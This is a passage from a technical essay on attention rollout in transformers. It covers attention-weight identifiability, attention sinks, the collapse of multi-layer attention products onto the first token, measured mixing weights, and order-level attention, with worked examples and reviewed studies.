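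Let a be the row of weights and T the table of value vectors after the output matrix, with one row per token. The head's output is aT. An alternative a + b gives the same output if bT = 0, and its entries are still shares if the entries of b sum to 0 and no entry of a + b is negative. With n tokens and value vectors of d entries, the two equations put at most d + 1 conditions on the n entries of b, so some nonzero b satisfies them when n is greater than d + 1. The softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so a small enough multiple of b also keeps all the weights positive. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so alternatives exist for every text of 66 tokens or more. For a text of 512 tokens, there are at least 447 independent directions in which the weights can change without changing the head's output.

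Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) objected in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that the head must also be able to produce the alternative weights. Queries and keys have 64 entries each, so the full table of scores they produce has a rank of at most 64, meaning that at most 64 of its rows are linearly independent. The researchers took film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, constructed 1,000 alternatives for each, and worked out the scores that would produce them. Every table of scores had a rank above 64, so the head could not have produced it. But they drew the alternatives at random, which is a poor way to find the unusual ones that a head could produce, and they conclude only that weights are more identifiable than people had thought.

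This objection to the first premise seems weaker than the one about value vectors. It is a problem for inferring the weights from the output, but rollout takes the weights directly from the model. In the example, a head that uses weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 gets 1.2 of its total of 2 from the second token, even though other weights would have given the same total.

Brunner and colleagues split each row of attention weights into a part that has no effect on the output and a remainder, which they call effective attention. In BERT, the raw weights and effective attention became less alike as texts got longer. The raw weights peaked at the marker that separates segments of text in the middle layers, and at punctuation between layers 10 and 12. Both peaks disappeared in effective attention, so some of the most prominent features of BERT's attention maps don't affect the heads' output.

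Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, defend attention using a refined version of effective attention. Effective attention can contain negative numbers and need not sum to 1, so they remove a slightly smaller part of the original weights and keep the sum at 1. They found that when the original weights and Wiegreffe and Pinter's alternatives gave the same predictions, their refined weights were also the same. Replacing one set of refined weights with another changed the predictions, and they conclude that attention has a causal role.

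Some part of the attention matrix almost certainly has a causal role, since the network uses it to compute the output. The refined weights are harder to read as shares than Naim and Asher suggest. They offer a proof that the weights can never be negative, but the three-token example contradicts it. For weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, their procedure gives about 0.76, 0.33 and −0.09. These still sum to 1 and the output is still 1.15, but −9% is meaningless as a proportion of information, and rollout could not treat it as a probability.

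### What averaging the heads hides

Rollout also loses information by averaging the heads' attention weights. Suppose a layer has two heads and two tokens, and multiplying each value vector by the output matrix gives a single number that raises or lowers the score of some answer. Head A gives the tokens weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and head B gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The average weight is 0.5 for each token, regardless of the value vectors.

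| Case | Average weights | Contribution of token 1 | Contribution of token 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values are 2 in head A and 0.1 in head B | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.81 | 0.29 |
| Same values, but the heads exchange their weights | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.29 | 1.81 |
| Values are 2 in head A and −2 in head B | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.6 | −1.6 |

Rollout gives both tokens the same score in all three cases. In the first case, head B adds so little that its weights hardly matter, and token 1 provides 86% of the total. In the second, the heads swap weights, so token 2 provides the 86%, but the average weights stay the same. In the last case, token 1 supports the answer and token 2 counts against it equally strongly.

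Averaging over heads loses more information when rollout multiplies the averaged matrices. Ignoring residual connections, the product of two averaged matrices is the average over all pairs of one head from each layer. With eight heads per layer there are 64 pairs, and each has a weight of 1/64. But a head in the second layer may depend heavily on one earlier head's output and hardly at all on another's. Rollout weights both pairs equally, so it can show a path through the network that carries very little information.

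### Changing attention in transformers

The 2019 dispute encouraged researchers to intervene on transformers instead of only reading their attention maps, a change that *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews. Researchers may set part of the network to zero, or replace it with its value from a run on a different input (called patching), and measure the change in the output. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes such interventions as the gold standard for finding which components matter.

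Patching results often disagree with the attention weights. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) examines a small transformer trained on a problem in number theory, with one input position for each whole number. Positions 11 and 13 received the most attention, but patching had the largest effect at position 31, which received a weight of less than 0.01. Position 13 had the second-largest effect, and position 11 was not among the top ten. The attention weights correctly suggested that prime-numbered positions matter, but did not show which ones matter most.

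*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five kinds of message inserted into a language model's context. In 36 matched cases, it measures the attention from the model's last 50 tokens to the message, averaged over the heads of one layer. Only one kind of message changed the model's behavior, and two of the others received more attention.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, directly increased attention to function words, which some researchers think help a model hold on to context. They counted articles, ten common prepositions and punctuation marks as function words. Before the softmax, they added a constant of up to 2 to the attention score of every function word, in all layers and heads. With a constant of 2, attention to these words rose by 16%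 to 24%.

This did little to improve the models' performance. GPT-2, with 10 random seeds and 100 text samples, showed no significant improvement at any distance, and neither did the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, with only two seeds. OPT-1.3B, with five seeds and 50 samples, improved by an average of 1.6 percentage points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens but got slightly worse at 40 to 90, so the net effect was about zero. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 got worse by up to 5 points, but again with only two seeds. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes what a model does rather than causing it, and that function words matter because of what their vectors contain.

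They acknowledge several limits. They verified the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, where the average weight rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in the smaller Llama. At longer distances, an attention sink might have absorbed the change. They also tried only one kind of intervention, applied it identically in every head, and tested it only on English encyclopedia text and on models with no more than 3.2 billion parameters.

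The experiment has other problems. Adding 2 to a score multiplies a token's share by about 7.4 before rescaling, so a rise of 16% to 24% means the rescaling cancelled most of the increase. The outcome is also hard to interpret, because Dangal and Shakya report it as "degradation", a term they define formally only for attention. Finally, the experiment tests whether more attention to function words is useful, which is not quite the first premise, since articles and commas could contribute more to the output without improving it.

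One of Dangal and Shakya's supporting experiments even counts against their argument. They gave the models four similar facts and tested whether the right name ranked above the other three. With the fact 80 tokens back, OPT succeeded in 84% of trials and the smaller Llama in 58.5%. They say this is the opposite of what one would predict from attention. But OPT's attention falls off less with distance (by 82% at 80 tokens, against 90% for Llama), so the model that keeps more attention on distant tokens also retrieves better. Two models are too few to establish a link in either direction.

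Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention*, improved performance on logic problems by changing attention. Each problem lists numbered rules, and the model refers to a rule by a label such as "Rule14" as it reasons. They looked for heads in which tokens mostly attend to themselves or copy an earlier stretch of text. These made up 7% to 20% of all heads. While the model read the prompt, they strengthened the links in those heads between each label and the text of its own rule, and suppressed links to the text of other rules.

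With the main prompt, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3's accuracy rose from 79.7% to 82.5% on ProofWriter, a set of five-step deductions, a gain of 17 correct answers out of 600. OLMo 2's accuracy rose from 51.3% to 54.3% on puzzles about the order of objects, a gain of 9 out of 300. With a shorter prompt, Qwen3 gained 4.4 points on FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by experts. Other results did not change, such as Phi-4's 76.3% on ProofWriter, and a few fell by less than a point.

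The two studies are compatible. Dangal and Shakya pushed attention toward a whole class of words regardless of the text's content, while Nguyen and colleagues used their knowledge of the problem to connect each label with the one rule it stands for. The first approach could easily fail where the second works. The tasks and model sizes also differ.

The evidence that single heads matter where averages do not is mixed. Nguyen and colleagues also tried changing all the heads, and this helped too in the two 32-billion-parameter models. Choosing heads made the gains more consistent across models and datasets, so the choice probably has some value, but much of the benefit may come from choosing the right links. Comparing the chosen heads with an equal number of random ones would help to separate the two explanations. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026)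 includes such a baseline in a test that switches heads off. The answer matters little for rollout, whose scores come from existing weights averaged over all heads. Improving a model by changing some of those weights doesn't show that their original sizes measured contribution.

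## Why rollout drifts to the first token in causal language models

Even if attention weights did measure contribution, multiplying them across layers would give misleading scores in a causal language model. The causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself. Rollout describes a random walk over tokens, and a walk that reaches the first token can never leave it. Each layer gives the remaining walks another opportunity to reach it, so with enough layers the first token receives almost all of the score, regardless of the text. This happens faster when the first token receives more attention, and in large language models it often receives most of it.

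### Attention sinks

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, came across the problem while trying to run language models on very long texts. To save memory, they kept only the keys and values of the latest 1,024 tokens. Once the first tokens had dropped out, Llama-2-13B's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, rose to 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens along with the latest 1,020 brought it down to 5.40. When they replaced those four tokens with line breaks, perplexity was 5.60, so the model needed tokens at the start of the text, but their content mattered little.

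Attention maps of the smaller Llama-2-7B fit this result. Tokens attended mostly to their neighbors in the first two layers and heavily to the first token in all later layers.

Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the softmax. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so the head has to assign weight to some tokens even when nothing in the text matches a query. Nearly every later token can attend to the first few tokens, so training easily turns them into sinks for this weight.

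Most of this attention seems to have very little effect on the tokens that receive it. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's keys and values are much shorter vectors than those of other tokens. Its key still gets high scores because it points in a similar direction to the queries. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, the head attends to the marker that opens every text. The marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest, so attending to the marker leaves the receiving token almost unchanged.

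Barbero and colleagues think models learn sinks because they need a way to limit mixing. Each attention layer averages vectors, and repeated averaging makes them more alike. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, compares this to stirring dollops of paint until only one color remains. A head that attends to the opening marker does little mixing. When Barbero and colleagues changed a single word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through Gemma 7B if they had removed the marker. They expected larger models to need stronger sinks, and in the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt went to the marker. This account is compatible with the softmax account, which explains where spare attention goes but not why a model has so much of it.

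Other researchers have looked for the layer where a sink forms. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama-2-7B, the first token's vector becomes much longer at the same layer where the sink appears. Sinks also persist in sequences of random tokens. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that the extremely large entries in such vectors, known as massive activations, emerge within one layer instead of building up gradually.

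Sinks are a serious problem for rollout. A head that gives the marker a weight of 0.8 is mostly idle, but rollout counts 80% of the head's output as information from the marker. If Barbero and colleagues are right, sinks slow the movement of information between tokens, yet rollout counts them as the main route for that information.

Sinks can occur beyond the first token. In the translation model NLLB-200, they are language tags and punctuation marks, wherever these appear. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) warns that these sinks distort any analysis based on attention weights. Diffusion language models have no causal mask and refine a whole text in repeated passes. Their sinks can move or vanish between passes, as *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes. Rollout's drift to the first token specifically requires a causal mask.

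### How fast the first token takes over

Suppose that in every layer, every token gives at least 0.1 of its mixed weight to the first token. Mixed weight here means the weight after rollout's half-and-half mixing with the identity matrix, so 0.1 corresponds to an attention weight of only 0.2. A walk that has not yet reached the first token then has at most a 0.9 chance of avoiding it in the next layer. After 32 layers, the share that remains for all other tokens together is at most

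0.9^32 ≈ 0.034, or about 3%

With a mixed weight of at least 0.3, the limit is

0.7^32 ≈ 0.000011, or about 0.001%

If every token's attention weight on the first token were 0.8, close to the average for the largest Llama 3.1, the mixed weight would be 0.4 and the remainder about 0.000008%. Real weights vary between layers and tokens, so these figures only illustrate how fast rollout collapses onto the first token.

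Dropping the first token and rescaling the other scores removes the largest score, but the causal mask still biases rollout toward the other early tokens. The next example shows this with three tokens and no sink. In every layer, each token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens. The mixed weights are (1, 0, 0) for the first token, (0.25, 0.75, 0) for the second and (0.17, 0.17, 0.67) for the third. The table gives the rollout scores for the last position.

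| Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 2's share after removing token 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.9% | 23.6% | 44.4% | 34.7% |
| 8 | 83.9% | 12.2% | 3.9% | 75.8% |
| 32 | 99.98% | 0.02% | 0.0002% | 98.8% |

After 32 layers, removing the first token puts the second in its place at the top of the ranking. The attention weights in this example don't favor any token, so the ranking comes entirely from the mask and the number of layers. Order-level attention, which splits rollout by the number of attention steps, is a more careful way to address the problem.

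### The collapse theorem

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that the product of attention matrices collapses in this way for a simplified network with one attention head per layer and no residual connections or feed-forward blocks. The proof assumes that the query and key matrices stay below a fixed size at every depth, and that the product of the value matrices does not grow without limit.

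Under these assumptions, the first token's share of the product approaches 1 for every output position as the number of layers grows. The share of a later token, at position j, shrinks exponentially. In a product of t + 1 attention matrices, it is at most

C × (1 − (j − 1)ε)^t

where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1.

The proof uses the fact that bounded matrices keep the attention scores within a fixed range, so the softmax gives every permitted token a weight of at least some positive minimum, ε. In each layer, every position from j onward therefore gives at least ε to each of the j − 1 tokens before j. The mask prevents those tokens from containing anything from token j, so at least (j − 1)ε of each position's weight goes to tokens that add nothing to token j's share. Each layer therefore shrinks token j's largest share by at least that proportion, and repeating the argument for every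 layer gives the bound.

Limiting each token's attention to a fixed number of recent tokens slows the collapse but doesn't prevent it. The weight still ends up on the first token in the limit, because later tokens reach it through intermediate positions. If the first K tokens can all attend to each other, the weight ends up shared among all K. Wu and colleagues point out that earlier experiments found attention sinks in the same places, and that sinks weakened when researchers replaced the softmax with a function that can set weights to exactly zero. They conclude that sinks arise from the structure of the mask. The match is suggestive, but a sink is a large weight within one layer, while the theorem concerns the product over many layers. That product can collapse without any sink, as it does in the uniform example above.

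Many models also have a positional encoding that favors nearby tokens, which works against the drift. Wu and colleagues estimate that if the encoding lowers the attention score by m for each position of distance, the product peaks about t/(e^m − 1) positions back after t layers. With m = 0.8, the value they use in their experiments, the peak is about 26 tokens back after 32 layers and 52 after 64. They also trained small attention-only networks to find a matching item among eight. Adding layers increased the bias toward early items under every positional encoding they tried.

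The large weights that researchers have measured on sinks are a better reason than the theorem to expect collapse at realistic depths. If ε were 0.001, the theorem's bound on the second token's share would still be about 97% of C at t = 32, so the theorem alone does not show that 32 layers are enough for collapse.

A collapsed product also does not mean that the model ignores the rest of the text. If it did, prompts that open with the same marker would all get the same answer. Lee and Clark (2026), in *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling*, derive a formula that helps to separate the two. They show that the sensitivity of the vector at position d to a small change at position s, r layers earlier, is at most

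C^r × [the product of (I + A) over the r layers](d, s)

for some constant C, which is not the one in the collapse theorem. If A is the head-averaged attention matrix, the product of the (I + A) terms is 2^r times the rollout matrix, because rollout halves every factor. With C = 1 and 32 layers, the upper limit on sensitivity is therefore about 4.3 billion times the rollout score. A token with a rollout score of one in a million could still have a large influence without violating the bound.

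### When every output position gets the same map

Rollout is supposed to give a separate set of scores for each output position. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua studied how it loses this ability with a quantity called the Dobrushin coefficient, which measures how different the rows of a matrix are. For two rows i and k of a rollout matrix R, take the smaller of the two entries in each column and add these up. The total is the overlap between the rows, and the coefficient is 1 minus the smallest overlap between any two:

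κ(R) = 1 − min over i, k of [sum over j of min(R(i, j), R(k, j))]

The coefficient is 0 when all rows are the same and 1 when at least two rows do not overlap. In the earlier two-layer example, the rollout rows for the three output positions are (1, 0, 0), (0.475, 0.525, 0) and (0.3775, 0.2, 0.4225). The first and third rows overlap least, by 0.3775, so the coefficient is 0.6225.

Biccari and colleagues show that when the coefficient is small, every row is close to the average row, because the absolute differences between any row and the average add up to less than 2κ. The map then hardly depends on the output position. A user could ask which tokens led to a name at position 40 of a document and which led to a verdict at position 90, and get practically the same scores for both.

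In a causal model, this loss and the drift to the first token are the same thing. The first row is always (1, 0, 0, …), so its overlap with any other row equals that row's score for the first token. Every other pair of rows overlaps by at least the smallest of these scores. The Dobrushin coefficient is therefore the largest share assigned to tokens other than the first at any position. Without a causal mask, the rows can also become alike, but they may converge to any distribution, including a uniform one.

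Biccari and colleagues trained transformers on tabular data, not text, and without a causal mask. The models predicted people's ages from 72 metabolic and clinical measurements, with one token per measurement and no positional encoding. The coefficient fell from 0.17 with 3 layers to 0.0000015 with 20. Accuracy hardly changed, so the collapse of the rollout matrix didn't reflect any loss of ability.

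These values are close to what rollout would give if the rows of each attention matrix were identical. The rows of the product would then differ only because of the identity matrix that rollout adds by convention. Its coefficient in the product would halve with each layer, reaching 0.125 after 3 layers and 0.00000095 after 20. Much of the remaining difference between output positions therefore seems to come from the added identity matrix.

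The measured decline is an empirical result, because Biccari and colleagues' proof that rows must become alike with depth assumes a further condition on the attention matrices. They also compared rollout with gradient-based scores. On average, the two methods shared at least half of their six top-ranked measurements, but the correlation across all 72 measurements was near zero. The researchers say that they are not offering a causal explanation and that their experiments do not establish that the variables rollout ranks highly matter to the model.

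### Measuring the mixing weight in each layer

Adding the identity matrix slows the collapse but doesn't stop it, because rollout still credits half of every layer's update to attention. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* proposes measuring the mixing weight instead. Let r be the table of vectors that enters an attention block and a the block's output, so that the new table is r + a. Write ‖r‖ for the size of a table, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The mixing weight is

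λ = (‖r + a‖ + ‖a‖ − ‖r‖) / (2‖r + a‖)

This is a Shapley value with two players, the residual connection and attention. It averages the size of attention's output, a, with the amount that adding a increases the size of r, then divides by the size of r + a. Suppose r has size 10 and a has size 2. If they are at right angles, r + a has size 10.2 and λ is about 0.11. If they point in the same direction, λ is 0.17, and if they point in opposite directions, it is 0. The corrected rollout uses (1 − λ)I + λA in each layer, with that layer's λ.

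A smaller mixing weight makes a large difference over many layers. If every token gives the first token an attention weight of 0.2 at each layer, standard rollout leaves about 3% for all the other tokens combined after 32 layers. With λ = 0.11 throughout, about half would remain.

The paper also proves a more general version of the collapse theorem. It makes similar assumptions about bounded matrices and allows any sequence of mixing weights. As the number of layers grows, there are two possible outcomes:

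- If the mixing weights add up to a finite total, every output position keeps a positive share of its own token, so rollout doesn't collapse onto the first token.
- If their total grows without limit, rollout collapses completely.

Any fixed positive weight, including rollout's one half, falls under the second case. Weights of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on avoid collapse because their sum is finite, while weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on lead to collapse because their sum is infinite. Real models have finitely many layers, so the theorem can't be used to tell which case a particular model belongs to. It is still useful in practice because it shows that the total amount of mixing drives the drift. Over 32 layers, this total is 16 for standard rollout and about 3.5 if λ averages 0.11.

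The researchers tested the method on ten models released between 2022 and 2025, with 3 to 176 billion parameters and 28 to 80 layers. Five of them (Falcon-RW-7B, two MPT models and two BLOOM models) use ALiBi, a positional encoding that lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. The other five (three Qwen2.5 models, Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B) use rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys according to their positions. The researchers tested each model on 256-token texts from three collections, which gives 30 settings. In each setting, they averaged the gradient influence at each position over all the texts and compared the resulting profile with the one from rollout.

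They report the difference as a Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the influence would have to move to turn one profile into the other, as a fraction of the text's length. In a text of 256 tokens, a distance of 0.60 means an average move of about 153 positions, and 0.09 means about 23.

| Comparison | Attention only (λ = 1) | Standard mixing (λ = 1/2) | Measured mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
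| Gradient influence, 256 tokens, mean of 30 settings | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Blank-out, 256 tokens, mean of ten models | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Gradient influence, 2,048 tokens, five rotary models | 0.67–0.76 | 0.55–0.74 | 0.04–0.12 |
| Gradient influence, 2,048 tokens, ALiBi models with 48 and 70 layers | 0.74–0.82 | 0.45–0.49 | 0.07–0.16 |
| Gradient influence, 2,048 tokens, ALiBi models with 30 to 36 layers | 0.45–0.46 | 0.15–0.20 | 0.14–0.16 |

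Measured influence was often U-shaped, higher at the beginning and end of a text than in the middle. Measured mixing reproduced this shape, while the attention-only version put most of its weight near the first token. Standard mixing did almost as badly at 256 tokens. It came close to measured mixing only in the shallower ALiBi models with long texts. This is probably because ALiBi keeps each step of the walk short, so about 30 layers are too few to carry most of the weight back to the start.

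The improvement is large, but the two baselines are very poor. If a profile has nearly all its weight on the first token, its distance from the measured profile is the average position of the measured influence. A distance of 0.62 therefore suggests that influence was, on average, about 62% of the way through the text. A profile with all its weight on the last token would have had a distance of about 0.38, which is better than standard mixing.

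The result also depends on how the mixing weight is measured. A simpler formula, ‖a‖ / (‖r‖ + ‖a‖), gave a mean distance of 0.24 on one of the collections, compared with 0.10 for the Shapley formula. It did worse on all five rotary models, with a distance of 0.48 for the largest. The Shapley formula may do better because it accounts for attention's output reinforcing or canceling what is already there.

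A further experiment gives some independent support. In six models, the researchers multiplied the output of every attention block by 0.8 or 1.2 and used the original measurements to predict how influence would shift. They predicted the direction correctly in all 24 comparisons, although four of the measured shifts were too small to distinguish from zero. They usually overestimated the size of the shift. With a factor of 0.8, they predicted that the influence of the last 26 tokens in the smaller BLOOM model would rise by 8.4 percentage points, but it rose by only 2.3.

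None of this tests rollout as people normally use it, on the attention weights from a single text. For the ALiBi models, the researchers removed content from the attention scores, leaving only the causal mask and the distance penalties. Attention sinks therefore played no part in those comparisons, and standard rollout on the models' actual weights might do worse. For the rotary models, they used contributions that account for the value and output matrices, averaged over the texts. All three columns of the table use these substitutes and differ only in the mixing weight.

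The evidence therefore supports using measured mixing to describe how much influence each position has on average over a collection of texts. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* aims to describe this average and does not claim to explain single inputs. An average profile can't explain a single input because it gives position 5 the same score in every text of the same length, whether the token there is "not" or "the".

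## Splitting rollout by the number of attention steps

Another way to deal with rollout's collapse is to split the rollout matrix into parts and keep only those that have not collapsed. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* by grouping the paths through a model according to how many times they pass through attention. They call the average of each group order-level attention. *PRiME* uses the simplest kind, first-order attention, in place of rollout in its experiment on mental-health text.

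### Expanding the product

In each layer, a path either passes through attention or bypasses it along the residual connection. For a two-layer model with head-averaged attention matrices A_1 and A_2, multiplying out the brackets gives

(A_2 + I)(A_1 + I) = I + (A_1 + A_2) + A_2 × A_1

The first term covers paths that bypass attention in both layers, the middle two cover paths that use it once, and the last covers paths that use it twice. With N layers, the expansion has 2^N terms, because each layer doubles the number of choices. There are C(N, k) ways to choose k layers out of N, and order-k attention is the average of the terms for all these choices:

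O_k = (1/C(N, k)) × sum over all choices of k layers of the product of their attention matrices

Rollout is then a weighted average of the orders:

R = (1/2^N) × [C(N, 0) × O_0 + C(N, 1) × O_1 + … + C(N, N) × O_N]

The factor 1/2^N comes from the halving in every layer of rollout, a step that Liang and colleagues leave out. Each row of O_k sums to 1, so order k makes up exactly C(N, k)/2^N of the rollout scores.

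In the earlier three-token example, the last row of rollout splits as follows:

| Attention steps | Number of terms | Order-level attention for the last token | Share of rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.71, 0.20, 0.09 | 1/4 |

Adding the terms before averaging gives the same scores as before:

¼ × [(0, 0, 1) + (0.8, 0.6, 0.6) + (0.71, 0.20, 0.09)] = (0.3775, 0.20, 0.4225)

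Token 1 ranks first in orders 1 and 2, so token 3's lead under rollout comes entirely from order 0.

### What first-order attention drops

First-order attention is (A_1 + … + A_N)/N, the average of attention over all layers and heads. It involves no matrix multiplication, so it leaves out every path on which information moves more than once. Abnar and Zuidema invented rollout to trace those paths.

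In the phrase "the key to the cabinets", suppose the second "the" gives "key" a weight of 0.8 in layer 1, and "cabinets" gives that "the" a weight of 0.5 in layer 2. This path adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the second-order score of "key" for "cabinets". But if "cabinets" never attends to "key" directly, the first-order score of "key" is zero. First-order attention counts the layer-2 weight as a weight on the word "the", which is the same mistake as treating the weights in a single late attention map as weights on the input words.

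An average also ignores the order of the layers. Swapping the two attention matrices in the three-token example leaves the first-order scores at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, but changes the second-order scores to 0.68, 0.23 and 0.09.

In a model with N layers, first-order attention makes up N/2^N of rollout. With 32 layers, that is 32 terms out of about 4.3 billion, or less than one part in a hundred million. About 95% of rollout comes from terms with 11 to 21 attention steps. Findings about first-order attention therefore don't show how rollout behaves, even though *PRiME* calls its experiment "first-order attention rollout".

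The share is this small partly because rollout fixes the mixing weight at one half. With a mixing weight of λ in every layer, the share of order k is

C(N, k) × λ^k × (1 − λ)^(N − k)

If λ were 0.11 in all 32 layers, first-order attention would make up 9.5% of rollout, and the first three orders together would make up about half. Low orders may therefore matter more in real models than standard rollout implies, which is a good reason to study them. But paths with two or more attention steps would make up about 88% of the total.

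### Why sinks are weaker at low orders

When Liang and colleagues plotted rollout, nearly all the weight fell on a few unimportant tokens, called sinks, such as the marker that opens every text in Llama. The maps of different texts looked much the same. First-order attention had the weakest sinks, and second-order attention had stronger ones. Liang and colleagues suggest that a model needs fewer mixing steps than it has layers, so the longest paths mix too much and end up with a similar bias.

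The long paths also look alike because each is a product of many attention matrices, which is the same reason rollout collapses. *Attention is Not All You Need* (2021) had already split attention networks into paths of this kind. It suggests that networks avoid the collapse by relying on short paths, and compares this with earlier work on residual networks, where the effective paths were much shorter than the network's full depth.

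Under a causal mask, the first token's share grows with each order. If every later token gives the first token a weight of p in every layer, order-k attention gives it a total of

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.5, this is 50% for the first order, 75% for the second and 87.5% for the third. At order 16, the middle of the range for a 32-layer model, it is 99.998%.

So sinks are weaker at low orders largely because of how the scores are calculated. First-order attention doesn't remove them, because it gives a sink the average of the weights it receives across layers. If that average is 0.8, the sink still gets 80% of the score. Liang and colleagues had to set the largest weight in each row to zero to see the rest of the pattern.

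### Similar maps in different models

Liang and colleagues compared 12 models with 12 to 42 layers to see whether different models produce similar maps for the same text. Six are causal models from the Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families, and the other six are versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, which have no causal mask.

They took 1,000 sentences and kept at most the first 50 words of each. In each map, they set to zero any weight more than three standard deviations above its row's average, then turned the map into an image of 50 by 50 pixels. They trained an image classifier on maps from four models to recognize which sentence a map came from, and tested it on maps from a model in a different family. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time.

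The table shows the classifier's accuracy on the causal models. The ALTI method uses both the attention weights and the vectors that tokens contribute. It originally covered only models without a causal mask, so Liang and colleagues derived a causal version.

| Model tested | Rollout | ALTI | First-order | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 27.9% | 22.6% | 52.6% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2 7B | 7.7% | 15.5% | 49.2% | 49.9% |
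| Gemma 2 2B | 52.6% | 69.3% | 93.1% | 89.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26.0% | 71.8% | 92.4% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66.1% | 85.6% | 94.6% | 90.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7% | 79.8% | 94.1% | 91.9% |

First-order attention beat rollout and ALTI on every causal model. On the smaller ELECTRA, it reached 95.2%, against 86.8% for ALTI and 13.6% for rollout. The best low order depends on the texts. On the smaller Qwen2, third-order attention reached 76.5%, well above first-order attention, but with film reviews it reached only 66.9%, against 80.0% for first-order attention.

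In a second test, which needed no trained classifier, Liang and colleagues took a map from one model and used a standard measure of image similarity to find the closest of another model's 1,000 maps. Between causal models from different families, the closest map came from the same text 83% to 96% of the time for first-order maps and 57% to 90% for third-order maps.

The similarity comes from training. When Liang and colleagues randomized the parameters of the source models, or shuffled their layers before running them, the classifier's accuracy fell to between 0.2% and 1.6%. This rules out the causal mask and the test procedure as the main cause.

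It doesn't rule out that the maps mostly show where the punctuation is. Trained models often give punctuation marks a lot of attention, and three commas can be placed among 50 words in 19,600 ways, so a map that showed little more than the positions of the commas might be enough to tell most of 1,000 texts apart.

More importantly, similarity across models is not a sign of faithfulness. An explanation of one model's answer should include whatever is peculiar to that model, so a more faithful method could score worse on these tests. Liang and colleagues themselves suggest that methods like ALTI do worse because they reflect each model's individual characteristics.

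Models with equally recognizable maps can also perform very differently. The classifier did about as well on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 as on the 9-billion-parameter version. But when Liang and colleagues had both models find and label names, dates and similar items in sentences, the smaller one had an F1 score of 1.5% and the larger one 53.8%. Some of this gap may come from trouble with the required answer format, and the maps were made from plain sentences without the task instructions. Still, the part of the maps that the two models share is unlikely to explain why the larger one is so much better at this task.

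### Syntax and transferable adapters

To find out what the maps have in common, Liang and colleagues trained a network to parse sentences using only the maps as input. The network had to identify which word each word depends on grammatically. In "the key is lost", for example, "key" depends on "is" if "is" counts as the main verb. The table shows how often the network chose correctly.

| Model | First-order | Second-order | Third-order | Rollout |
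|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 63.6% | 60.6% | 55.2% | 50.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 62.3% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.0% | 58.9% | 51.0% | 53.8% |
| BERT-base | 81.3% | 72.9% | 66.4% | 46.2% |
| RoBERTa-base | 80.0% | 72.7% | 37.0% | 35.8% |
| ELECTRA-base | 81.2% | 77.5% | 50.7% | 50.4% |

The maps clearly contain information about syntax, and low orders contain more of it than rollout does. Liang and colleagues compare the orders only with rollout, so it is less clear how much of this information goes beyond word position. Many words depend on a neighbor, so attention to neighboring words can look like knowledge of grammar.

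Sashida, Kojima and colleagues (2026) checked for this in individual heads, in *Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths*. One link they studied connects a noun to the preposition that introduces its modifier, such as "book" to "of" in "a book of science". In Llama 3 8B, the best head found 83% of these links, but excluding neighboring words lowered this to 42%. For some other links, such as the one between "book" and "science", excluding neighbors made no difference. Position therefore accounts for some, but not all, of the apparent syntax.

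Liang and colleagues also put the similarity to practical use. They trained adapters, small networks that perform a task using only first- and second-order maps, on the maps of one model and then applied them unchanged to another's. One task was to choose which of 19 relations holds between two marked words. Qwen2 1.5B was right 7.7% of the time when simply prompted, while an adapter trained on Llama 3.2 3B was right 30.5% of the time on Qwen2's maps. (Their introduction gives 34.9% for this transfer, but in their results that figure belongs to an adapter trained on Qwen2 itself.)

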